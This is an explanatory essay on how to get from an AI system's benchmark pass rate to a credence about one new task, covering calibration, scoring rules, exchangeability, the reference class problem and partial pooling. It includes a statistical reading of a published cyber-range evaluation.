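# From a benchmark pass rate to the probability of success on one task

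## What a pass rate reports and what a credence about one task is

Developers, buyers and regulators of AI systems measure them largely with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for grading each attempt, and the result is usually a single percentage, such as 60% of the problems solved. That percentage describes attempts already made. Someone about to give the system a new problem wants to judge how likely the system is to solve it. People often use the benchmark percentage as if it were that probability, which can be reasonable or badly wrong depending on where the tested problems came from, what the person knows about the new problem, and how closely the conditions of use resemble those of the test.

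Official guidance gives more help with producing a pass rate than with using it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It covers in detail how to choose and run tests, but treats the interpretation of results as out of scope.

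### Systems, tasks, graders and credences

A benchmark tests a system, which is usually more than a language model. To turn a model into an agent, which uses tools and decides its own next steps, developers wrap it in a scaffold. This is software that supplies the tools, prompts and control flow. Computing resources also affect the pass rate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, with different amounts of computing resources and found a gap of 6 percentage points between the most and least generous set-ups. A pass rate therefore describes a system in a particular set-up, which the model's name alone does not identify.

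A task instance is one particular problem given to a system, with its own conditions for success. For example, "fix this bug in this version of this program, so that these tests pass" is an instance of the task type "fixing bugs". The same system may succeed at an instance in one run and fail in the next, because a model generates its output partly by chance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times and switched off the deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it. Outcomes still varied from run to run, and the paper lists causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server. Each task instance therefore has a per-task success probability, p, which is the share of repeated runs on that instance that would succeed.

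The grader is the test, program or person that marks an attempt as a success or failure. In what follows, "success" means that a grader marked the attempt as a success. Graders make mistakes, however. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, because earlier reviewers had found errors such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions in the other 24.

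A benchmark's pass rate is the share of attempts that the grader marks as successes. Often each task gets one attempt. When tasks are run several times, each run has its own pass rate, and these rates can be averaged. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of 500 tasks, which gave ten single-run rates. Their mean estimates how often a first attempt succeeds.

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, here the belief that a system will succeed at one task instance. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* treats "degree of confidence" as another name for it. Philosophers have long disputed what a statement such as "there's a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the dispute. Here it is enough to distinguish the probability p, which is a fact about a system and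 a task, from a credence, which a person holds and which depends on what that person knows. If p for some task is 0.95, a person who has never looked at the task may reasonably hold a credence of 0.6, and a colleague who has read it may hold 0.9.

### An example with 500 tasks

In an invented example, an agent attempts 500 coding tasks once each and solves 300. Of the 500 tasks, 400 are short and 100 are long. Ten of the 500 come from the same repository, which is one project's store of code.

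| Group | Tasks | Solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Short tasks | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Long tasks | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| One repository | 10 | 2 | 20% |

A manager has one new task and wants to know how confident to be that the agent will solve it. Each row of the table gives a possible answer.

### How to judge a credence

If the manager settles on 0.6 and the agent solves the task, that does not show that 0.6 was a good credence. A credence of 0.9 would have fitted the outcome better, and one of 0.3 would not have ruled it out. Meteorologists have the same difficulty. In its notes on forecast verification, the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR, 2018) starts from the rule that a single observation cannot verify a probabilistic forecast, and adds that rare events need more data than common ones.

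Judging probability forecasts takes a long series of them, longer than people tend to expect. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 25 unrelated tasks a 0.6 probability of success, the share that succeeds will still vary around 60% with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so 25 tasks are hardly enough to distinguish a true 60% from a true 70%. With 400 tasks, the standard deviation falls to about 2.5 points.

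Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 50 tasks, about 35 of them should succeed. This is a real but weak requirement. A forecaster who gives 0.6 to all 500 tasks in the example is perfectly calibrated, because 300 of them succeed. One who gives 0.7 to the short tasks and 0.2 to the long ones is also perfectly calibrated, but knows more about which tasks are likely to succeed.

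The Brier score reflects that difference. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the task succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Over the 500 tasks, the forecast of 0.6 for every task scores 0.24, and the forecast that uses length scores 0.20. Rabanser and colleagues report one minus this quantity, so higher is better in their results. Like calibration, the Brier score means little for one case. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European weather-forecasting centre ECMWF, defines it as a measure over a large sample.

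A third measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Giving every task 0.6 yields an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing, while forecasting by length yields 0.67. The AUC depends only on how the forecasts rank the tasks, not on whether the probabilities are the right size. Halving the length-based forecasts, to 0.35 for short tasks and 0.10 for long ones, would leave the AUC at 0.67 but worsen the Brier score to 0.30, which is worse than the score from giving every task 0.6.

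The pass-rate baseline is the forecast that gives every task the system's overall pass rate, which here is 0.6. A more sophisticated method should beat this baseline on new tasks. The forecast by length took its two numbers from the same 500 tasks used to score it. This makes it look more accurate than it is, but only slightly, because the groups are large.

### Two systems with the same 60%

Very different systems can have a pass rate of 60%. An even system might have a 0.6 probability of success on every task, while a split system always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both would score about 60% on a single run of a large benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues' central complaint about accuracy as a measure is that it does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails just as often but at random.

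A manager who knows only that the new task comes from the same source as the tested ones should have a credence of 0.6 in a first success with either system, even though no task has a p of 0.6 with the split system. After one failure, however, the even system still has a 60% chance of success on the next try, while the split system has no chance. Given three tries, the even system succeeds at least once on 94% of tasks and all three times on only 22%, if the runs are independent. For the split system, both figures are 60%.

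They differ also in how much there is to learn. If a forecaster gives credence q to a task whose success probability is p, the expected Brier score for that task is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the left-hand term, and makes it zero by setting q equal to p. The remaining term, p(1 − p), comes from chance in the system itself. For the even system it is 0.24 on every task, so studying the tasks cannot improve on the pass-rate baseline. For the split system it is zero, and a forecaster who could recognise the solvable tasks would never be wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the same researchers, notes that people can act on failures confined to a fixed and identifiable set of tasks, but cannot make targeted repairs when failures fall somewhere new in each run.

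Finding where a real agent falls between the extremes requires running each task more than once. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with what they call outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², with p estimated from the repeated runs. With exact values of p, outcome consistency is 0.04 for the even system and 1 for the split one. With five runs per task, the even system would score about 0.23 on average, because so few runs make it look more consistent than it is.

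Real agents seem to lie between the split system and the even system. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in repeated runs, and 12 of them passed every time. The coding agents in *SWE Atlas* (2026) had three tries at each task, and their scores were two to three times as high when one success was enough as when all three tries had to succeed. That ratio would be one for a split system and above four for an even system with a 60% pass rate.

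The invented agent is not an even system either, and the table is enough to show this without rerunning any tasks. If p were 0.6 on every task, the agent should have solved about 60 of the 100 long ones, give or take five or so, but it solved 20. The table doesn't show how the probability of success varies within each group. For example, the agent might have a 70% chance on every short task, or it might always solve the same 70% of them and never the others.

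### From 300 out of 500 to one new task

The manager has to make three inferences to get from the benchmark to a credence about the new task, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

One inference is from performance on the tested tasks to performance on similar, untested tasks. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first benchmark accuracy. They call performance across the wider collection of similar questions, here termed the task population, generalized accuracy. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, evaluators often publish one figure without making clear which of the two they mean. The best estimate may well be the same for both, but the uncertainty differs. Running the agent a hundred times on the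 same 500 tasks would establish its benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but not how it would have done on another 500. When the team compared models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Philosophers use the term direct inference for applying the rate to a single untested task. The usual justification is exchangeability, the judgement that the order of the tasks makes no difference to one's probabilities.

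Another inference is from the whole population to tasks like this one. Once the manager has read her task, she can no longer treat it as a random draw. If it is long, 20% looks like a better guide than 60%. If it comes from the repository in the table, the rate there is also 20%, but it is based on only ten tasks, so two more lucky runs would have doubled it. Choosing which group's frequency to use is the reference class problem, and there is evidence that the choice matters in practice. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) covers ten instances of each type of office task. One agent had a success rate of 78.7% and completed all ten instances for 40.6% of the types. If each instance had the same independent 78.7% chance of success, we would expect the agent to complete all ten for only about 9% of types. Successes evidently cluster by type, so knowing a task's type ought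 to change the credence.

The remaining inference is from test conditions to real use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "external validity" to mean whether test results carry over to real-world conditions, and advises evaluators to make prompts, interaction style and complexity as close to real use as is practical. A difference between the tested tasks or conditions and those met in use is called a distribution shift. In the example, the 500 tasks came with clear instructions and automatic tests. The manager's task may come with a vague request, a different scaffold, and a colleague as the grader instead of automatic tests. Another 10,000 tasks from the same source would give a more precise estimate of the pass rate for that source and might make the figure for the small repository usable, but they would all have the same clear instructions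 and automatic tests. Evidence about how the system performs under different conditions has to come from experiments that deliberately change them, or from observing the system in use.

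## Theory: from a pass rate to the next task

Suppose the manager knew something that no benchmark could tell her: across the whole task population from which her new task comes, the agent's next attempt would succeed on exactly 60% of tasks. Going from that fact to a credence of 0.6 about her own task is direct inference. Thorn, in *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, sets it out as an argument with two premises and a conclusion, which in her case would read:

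- The new task belongs to the task population.
- The agent succeeds on 60% of the tasks in that population.
- Therefore, the rational credence that the agent will succeed on the new task is 0.6.

This step relies on direct inference, a principle that the probability calculus doesn't supply. In *Probable Probabilities*, the philosopher John Pollock rejects the idea that statistics provide a few basic probabilities and the calculus then computes all the others anyone needs. Direct inference holds only if the person knows nothing relevant that sets the case apart. For instance, 0.6 is a bad credence if the manager has just watched the agent fail at this very task three times. Both premises can still be true in that case, so the step is not a deduction.

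### What sets a case apart

The inference usually no longer holds once we have information about a narrower group, such as the 20% pass rate on long tasks. This is the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach gave its standard formulation in a passage that Devanesan (2023) quotes in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*.

On Thorn's account, two sorts of narrower group do not defeat the inference. The first is a group about which the person has no information. For example, every task belongs to a group that contains only itself, in which the success rate must be 0% or 100%. The manager doesn't know which, so the uniqueness of her task is no objection to 0.6. The second is a gerrymandered group. The manager could put her new task together with the 200 tasks that the agent failed, and the success rate in this group of 201 would be at most 0.5%. That is no reason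 for pessimism, because she chose the other 200 tasks for having failed.

The inference also doesn't require all the tasks to be alike. Devanesan discusses a population in which 3% of people have a heart attack within ten years. Each person's probability might be either 0 or 1, but a doctor who knows only the 3% figure can do no better than assign a credence of 0.03 to any one patient. The split system described earlier is a case of this kind.

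### From the tested tasks to the population

In practice the manager lacks the premise about the population and has only the result that 300 of 500 tested tasks succeeded. In *The Basic Bayesian Blunder*, Kyburg recalls the traditional distinction between direct inference, which goes from a population to a sample, and inverse inference, which goes from a sample to a population. He writes that direct inference seemed unproblematic, but that people seemed to need inverse inference to obtain its general premises.

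Thorn and several earlier philosophers, including Kyburg, get those premises from the mathematical fact that almost all large subsets of a population have nearly the same success rate as the population. In the version that Thorn takes from Timothy McGrew, if n is at least 1/(4ε²δ), then more than a share 1 − δ of the subsets with n or more members have a success rate within ε of the population's. For a margin ε of 10 percentage points and a share 1 − δ of 95%, the required n is 500. The tested set is one of these subsets, so its success rate is probably close to the population's.

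The last step is a direct inference, with the benchmark as the single case. It does not assume that anyone drew the tasks independently, which is an advantage over the usual textbook argument. However, it assumes that nothing known distinguishes these 500 tasks from other sets of 500, and people who know how a benchmark was made often know of such a difference. An older dispute concerns whether direct inference can replace inverse inference at all. Teddy Seidenfeld criticised Kyburg's theory, and Spielman (1980), in *Seidenfeld's critique of Kyburgian statistics*, called the criticism unjustified.

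### Exchangeability and the next task

Bayesians can assign a probability to success on the next task without making a claim about a population. They start by judging the tasks to be exchangeable. For three tasks, the manager would then give "success, success, failure" the same probability as "failure, success, success". This assumption is weaker than treating the tasks as independent with a known success rate, in which case she would learn nothing about the next task from 500 results. With exchangeable tasks, she can learn from how many succeeded, but not from which ones did.

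Bruno de Finetti proved that someone who regards a series of tasks as exchangeable, however long it might go on, predicts as if each task were an independent trial with the same fixed but unknown success rate, θ, and as if they had a prior distribution over θ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) describes this as a one-to-one match between priors and exchangeable prediction rules. De Finetti thought θ could be dispensed with, since only the predictions mattered. θ is different from p, the success probability of one particular task. The values of p may differ greatly from task to task, and θ then corresponds to their average.

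The theorem leaves the prior open. A convenient choice is a beta distribution, which has a density proportional to

θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1)

and a mean of a/(a + b). If θ were known, the probability of a particular series with k successes in n tasks would be θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions, which gives

θ^(k + a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(n − k + b − 1).

This is again the shape of a beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. The credence that the next task succeeds is the mean of the new distribution:

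(k + a)/(n + a + b).

The prior therefore has the same effect as a + b earlier tasks, of which a succeeded. With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, so it treats all success rates as equally plausible, and the formula becomes Laplace's rule of succession, (k + 1)/(n + 2). The table compares the uniform prior with two others. The first, with a = b = ½, is another standard way to express ignorance. The second, with a = 6 and b = 4, suits someone who already has evidence equivalent to ten tasks with a 60% success rate.

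| Result | Raw pass rate | a = b = 1 | a = b = ½ | a = 6, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 500 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.318 | 0.450 |
| 0 of 50 | 0 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

Critics usually object to the prior. In *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, Kyburg accepts Bayes' theorem as mathematics but points out that the inference requires a known joint distribution. Nobody knows the right prior for a new agent. The standard reply is that with enough data, the prior has little effect. This is true with 500 tasks, where the three priors give results that agree to three decimal places. For 0 of 50, the credence varies by a factor of ten depending on the prior, so anyone who reports 0.019 should also state the prior.

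AI evaluators have begun to use this approach. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the uniform-prior version, among other methods, for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends the approach to graders that award partial credit and lets evaluators include earlier evidence in the prior where they can justify it.

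### When no attempt succeeds, or none fails

The textbook standard error for a pass rate is the square root of (rate × (1 − rate)/n). After 0 successes in 50 tasks, this formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the manager were certain that the agent could never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues give this as one reason to avoid the formula on small benchmarks.

A better bound is the highest success rate that would still leave at least a 5% chance of 50 failures in a row. If the success rate is q, the chance of no success in n tasks is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 50 tasks, the upper 95% bound is therefore about 6% (5.8% if calculated exactly).

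The same rule applies to failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 patients without complications. An agent with no failures in 50 tasks may still have a failure rate of up to 6%. It would need about 300 tasks without a failure to lower that bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

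The upper bound on the failure rate shows whether the tests can rule out some higher rate, but predicting results on the next tasks requires the whole distribution over possible rates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds out of caution can backfire when they enter further calculations. Suppose an agent has no failures in 50 tasks and the manager plans to give it ten more. With a uniform prior, the probability of at least one failure among the ten is 1 − 51/61, or 16%. If she instead treats the 6% bound as the failure rate, she gets 46% and might turn down a useful agent.

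### A narrow interval and a single outcome

For 300 successes in 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 64%. Even with the rate estimated this precisely, the outcome of the next task is hard to predict, because the interval describes uncertainty about the rate, not about whether a single task will succeed or fail.

A single outcome with a 0.6 chance of success has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Under the uniform prior, 0.24/503 of this, or about 0.0005, comes from not knowing θ, and the rest would remain even if θ were known. Not knowing the rate thus contributes about 0.2% of the uncertainty about the next task. A benchmark with 50,000 tasks would shrink the interval to less than half a percentage point either side of 60%, but the manager would be almost exactly as unsure about her one task as before.

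Extra tests are much more useful to someone with many tasks. If the manager plans to hand over 1,000 tasks, she should expect about 600 successes, with a standard deviation of 27. If she knew the rate exactly, the standard deviation would be about 15. Most of her uncertainty about the total comes from not knowing the rate exactly, and more testing can reduce that part.

For the single task, she would do better to learn about the task itself, for example by running the agent on it.

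### A second run on the same task

Suppose the agent tries the new task once and succeeds, and the manager wants to know how likely the agent is to succeed if she runs it again from the start. The success is evidence that this task is one of the easier ones for the agent. The strength of that evidence depends on how much p varies between tasks.

Let m and V be the mean and variance of p over the task population. Before any attempt, the outcome has a variance of m(1 − m). Of this, V comes from differences between tasks and the rest comes from chance within each task. The between-task share, r = V/(m(1 − m)), lies between 0 and 1.

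If runs on the same task are independent once p is fixed, two runs both succeed with probability p². Averaged over tasks, this is m² + V. Dividing by m, the probability that the first run succeeds, gives the probability of a second success after a first:

(m² + V)/m = m + V/m = m + r(1 − m).

After a failure, the same reasoning gives a probability of m(1 − r) that the next run succeeds. With m = 0.6, the results are as follows.

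| Between-task share r | Next run succeeds, after a success | Next run succeeds, after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The top row is the even system, and the bottom row is the split one. Where a real agent falls between them has to be measured. The formula also assumes that the grader's verdicts are correct. A faulty test that always rejects correct solutions would make a task look impossible and so raise r, no matter how capable the agent is.

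For more than two runs, the manager needs the shape of the distribution of p as well as its variance. If p follows a beta distribution, the earlier formula applies to a single task. Bowyer and colleagues use such a two-level model for questions that come in clusters, and it fits repeated runs equally well. With m = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the prior for one task has a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, so it counts as much as a single run. After three successes in ten runs, the probability of success on an eleventh run of that task would be (3 + 0.6)/(10 + 1), or about 0.33. The manager's credence for a different task from the same source would stay close to 0.6, because the ten runs add only one task to the 500 she had already seen.

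### Three successes in ten on one cyber range

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI tested this Anthropic model on "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

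The rule of succession gives a credence of 4/12, or 0.33, that an eleventh attempt on this range would succeed with the same model and budget. Ten runs leave p for this range very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.11 to 0.61. Still, the data support this inference because the attempts were repeated runs of one task under one set-up.

It would be a mistake to use the same 0.33 for a new range on the ground that the model "succeeds 30% of the time on ranges". The rule needs exchangeable cases, and an eleventh attempt on the old range is not exchangeable with a first attempt on a new one. For estimating the average over ranges, s runs on one randomly chosen range are worth only

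1/(r + (1 − r)/s)

single runs on different ranges. If r were 0.5, the ten attempts would be worth 1.8 ranges, and a million attempts would be worth no more than 2. A uniform prior also counts as two, so it would weigh at least as much as the data.

The model did not complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Its 6 completions of "The Last Ones" can't be pooled with the earlier version's 3 to give 9 of 20, because the two versions are different systems. The counts are also weak evidence of a difference between the versions on "The Last Ones", or between the two ranges for the newer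 version. Each comparison is 6 of 10 against 3 of 10, a gap of only about 1.4 standard errors.

The April report also gives Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of expert-level security challenges, which was 73% averaged over five runs. Because this rate covers a set of challenges, it is a more natural starting point for estimating the chance of success on a new one, provided the new one resembles those in the set.

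### Tasks that nobody drew at random

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that new tasks resemble the tested ones. Benchmark builders take tasks they can obtain and grade. They rarely draw tasks at random from a list of all the tasks they care about, and usually no such list exists.

In *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, Berk and Freedman (2001) argue that researchers cannot treat such data as a random sample just by assuming that it is one. They write about research on crime and punishment, but the manager has the same options. She can treat the 500 tasks as the entire population, in which case the 60% is exact but does not apply to new tasks. She can name a real population, such as every bug fixed in certain repositories last year, and assume that the 500 tasks are a random sample of it. That assumption is a factual claim about how the builders chose the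 tasks, and it is probably false. Or she can appeal to an imaginary population of "all tasks like these", but Berk and Freedman write that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary".

They also show that small departures from independence can matter. In one simulation, a probation officer issues a citation with probability 0.5 after a case that led to one and 0.1 after a case that did not. For 100 cases with 17 citations, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, but the correct figure is 5.8. In a variant where the officer looks back over four earlier cases, the correct standard error rises to 6.2 points and the dependence becomes hard to detect. Benchmark tasks that share a repository or an author could be similarly dependent, and the published error bars would then be too narrow.

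A follower of de Finetti would answer that exchangeability is one person's judgement about the 500 tested tasks and the new one, given what that person knows. It requires neither a population nor a random draw. Bowyer and colleagues insist that questions from different sub-tasks of a benchmark cannot be independent and identically distributed. Yet someone who sees only shuffled, unlabelled results can still regard them as exchangeable, until they learn which sub-task each result came from. This seems right as far as it goes, but Berk and Freedman's objection largely remains in another form. If the judgement rests on ignorance alone, the manager can defend her credence but has no assurance that such credences will match the frequencies she later meets.

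There are better grounds for assuming exchangeability, and the strongest is an actual random draw. If the manager's firm has a backlog of 2,000 tasks, she can pick 50 at random, run the agent on them, and apply the result to another task picked at random from the same backlog. A weaker but still useful ground is that the same people wrote the new task and the tested ones in the same period and put them through the same checks. She can test this by mixing the new task in with some of the tested ones and asking a colleague to pick it out. If the colleague can do so from features that affect difficulty, such as a vaguer request or a larger codebase, exchangeability fails.

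More benchmark results won't correct a mistaken judgement that the new task belongs in the series. They outweigh the prior over θ, but every calculation still depends on that judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related difficulty, due to Philip Dawid: a Bayesian forecaster is certain of being well calibrated in the long run, even though any sensible forecaster should suspect that the model could be wrong. The manager has to look for that error outside the model, by recording her credences for new tasks and comparing them with what happens.

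She may also find that exchangeability fails for the 500 tasks as a whole but is plausible within groups, such as the long tasks or those from one repository. De Finetti's theorem has extensions for this case, which is called partial exchangeability. In the two-level model of Bowyer and colleagues, each group has its own success rate, and these rates vary around an overall rate.

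## Theory: adjusting for what is known about the task

If the 500 tasks are exchangeable only within groups, the manager has to decide which groups to use. Her new task may be short, come from a particular repository and concern the program's speed, and each of these descriptions puts it in a group with a different success rate. John Venn described this reference class problem in the nineteenth century, long before Reichenbach, using life expectancy as his example. *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (Wallmann, 2017) quotes a passage in which Venn considers John Smith, an Englishman who comes from a certain part of England and lives in a certain province. Many such details bear on how long he will live.

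### A problem for every account of probability

Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as an objection to frequentism. Frequentists define the probability of success as a frequency in some group, so they have to say which group. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts of probability have the same problem. On a propensity account, for instance, a probability is the tendency of a type of set-up to produce an outcome, and the agent's attempt at the new task belongs to many types of set-up. A subjectivist can avoid the problem by requiring only that credences obey the probability calculus, but then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.95 are all acceptable credences for the new task, and the benchmark gives no reason to choose between them. A subjectivist who wants credences to follow frequencies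 still has to choose a group.

Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. The agent then has one probability of solving this task given that it is short, and another given that it is short and comes from this repository, but no single probability independent of such conditions. This removes the question of which number is the true one, but the manager still has to decide which to act on. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, adds that even one description can have different probabilities, since two mortality tables can give different rates for the same class of people. Two benchmarks could likewise give different pass rates for short tasks.

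Reichenbach's practical advice was to use the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, point out that "suitable" isn't easy to define. If statistics are suitable whenever they give an interval for the success rate narrower than 0% to 100%, a group with one tested task qualifies, because a single success excludes the very lowest rates at the usual 95% confidence level. Almost any new task would then belong to some tiny group whose results override hundreds of others.

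### Accuracy when the group rates are known

Advocates of Reichenbach's rule have mostly relied on its intuitive appeal. In *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, Thorn argues for it on grounds of accuracy. He compares policies he calls principled, which give the same credence to any two cases the forecaster cannot tell apart. This condition excludes an oracle that knows every outcome.

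Suppose the manager can distinguish short tasks from long ones but knows nothing else about them. A principled policy must then give all short tasks the same credence. The earlier formula for the expected Brier score on one task also works for a group, with the group's success rate in place of p, so no principled policy scores better than one that uses each group's success rate as its credence. Thorn proves the same for every proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which people expect to score best by reporting their actual credence. The table shows where the improvement from 0.24 to 0.20 in the 500-task example comes from.

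| Group | Share of tasks | Score with 0.6 for every task | Score with the group's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Long | 20% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| All | 100% | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The overall improvement equals the variance of the group rates around 60%. Dividing the tasks into groups that all had the same rate would therefore neither improve nor worsen the predictions. Four fifths of the improvement comes from the long tasks, where the 60% estimate was badly wrong.

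Thorn argues that the result holds within each of the narrowest groups separately, in reply to the objection that a policy with a worse total could still be preferable because some tasks matter more than others. If the manager can recognise the important tasks in advance, they form their own groups, and the best forecast for each group is again its own rate.

Wallmann points out that the argument fails if error is measured as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. For the short tasks, the manager would then do best to forecast 1 every time, which gives an average error of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7.

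It also concerns accuracy over all the tasks that fit a description, whereas the manager is asking about one. Wallmann reports two opposed views on this. John Pollock held that all cases are single cases, and that people who reason this way in each one will tend to be right. Jon Williamson prefers to limit the worst-case loss, and recommends the credence closest to 0.5 within a confidence interval for the rate. With an estimate of 25% and an interval from 10% to 40%, that credence is 0.4. Pollock's view seems right for a manager who will hand over many tasks in a year, but less convincing for one task on which a failure would be very damaging.

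### When the narrowest group is small

Thorn's result assumes that the forecaster knows the rates. But narrower groups usually contain fewer tested tasks, so their rates are less certain. Wallmann calls this the conflict of narrowness and precision.

A narrow group is worth using when its true pass rate differs from the overall rate by enough to outweigh the error in estimating it. If the true rate is f and the manager estimates it from n tasks, using the estimate adds its variance, f(1 − f)/n, to her expected Brier score on new tasks from the group. Using the overall rate of 60% instead adds (0.6 − f)². With ten tasks, the group's own rate is the better forecast only if f differs from 60% by more than about 15 percentage points. With 100 tasks, a difference of about 5 points is enough.

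Venn would have ignored very narrow groups, for what he called "a practical rather than a theoretical reason". Wallmann replies that people often need them. In personalised medicine, for example, the narrowest group with reliable statistics is often still too broad to help with diagnosis.

Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng proposed interval-based rules for such cases. The forecaster uses the broad group if the narrow group's interval contains the broad group's, and the narrow group if neither interval contains the other. Wallmann objects that tiny changes in the data can then change the answer completely. For example, the repository's 2 successes in 10 give a standard 95% interval of 2.5% to 55.6%, while the interval for all 500 tasks is 55.7% to 64.3%. Neither contains the other, so under these rules the manager should believe only that the rate is between 2.5% and 55.6%. With 3 successes in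 10, the repository's interval would be 7% to 65%, which contains the other, so she should believe that the rate is about 60%.

The rules also don't account for where in an interval the true rate is likely to be. Wallmann takes an example from Stone, in which a company orders urns with 51% red balls overall, but the share of red balls in its Taiwan division's urns is somewhere between 1% and 52%. Kyburg and Teng's rules give a ball drawn from a Taiwan urn a 0.51 probability of being red. Stone and Wallmann would bet on black, because nearly all of the Taiwan interval is below 50%.

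Thorn instead treats the narrow group as one of all the subsets of the broad group that have the same size. In one of his examples, a company of 100 soldiers has 25 non-commissioned officers (NCOs). Bill belongs to its ten-person command unit, of which either 20% or 30% are NCOs. Among the possible ten-person units that fit, slightly more have two NCOs than three, and the average share is 24.7%. Thorn uses this average as the credence that Bill is an NCO.

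Wallmann argues that the distribution behind this average does not match the frequencies in the world. The long tasks show how large the mismatch can be. If someone picked 100 of the 500 tasks at random, the share solved would have a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points around 60%. The 20% rate on long tasks is nine standard deviations below 60%. People define groups by features such as length because they suspect that those features matter, so real groups differ much more than random subsets do. Wallmann proposes a Bayesian analysis of the narrow group's data with a more realistic prior.

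### Partial pooling

Statisticians commonly obtain such a prior from the other groups in the same data. Partial pooling estimates a group's rate by a weighted mix of its own results and the overall rate. It uses the beta prior described earlier, with the prior's mean at the overall rate m and a weight of K tasks. For a group with k successes in n tasks, the estimate is

(k + Km)/(n + K).

If the prior is worth 20 tasks at 60%, it counts as 12 successes in 20. For the repository with 2 successes in 10, the estimate is (2 + 12)/(10 + 20), or 0.47. The repository's own rate of 20% gets one third of the weight, and the overall rate gets two thirds. With 20 successes in 100 tasks, the repository's rate would get much more weight, and the estimate would be 0.27. With a single failed task, the estimate would be 0.57. No threshold excludes small groups, so one extra success in ten can never reverse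 the answer.

The weight K need not be a guess, because the data contain evidence about how much the groups differ. Suppose the 500 tasks come from 50 repositories with ten tasks each. If every repository had a true rate of 60%, the observed rates would still vary by chance, with a variance of 0.24/10 = 0.024. Suppose the observed variance, S², is 0.0343. The excess reflects real differences, and the variance of the true rates is

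τ² = (S² − m(1 − m)/n)/(1 − 1/n) = (0.0343 − 0.024)/0.9 = 0.0114.

A beta distribution with mean m and weight K has a variance of m(1 − m)/(K + 1). Setting this equal to τ² gives

K = m(1 − m)/τ² − 1 = 0.24/0.0114 − 1,

or about 20. The true rates then have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the observed rates had varied no more than chance predicts, K would be infinite and every repository would get 0.6. If the agent had solved all ten tasks in some repositories and none in the rest, K would be zero and each repository would keep its own rate.

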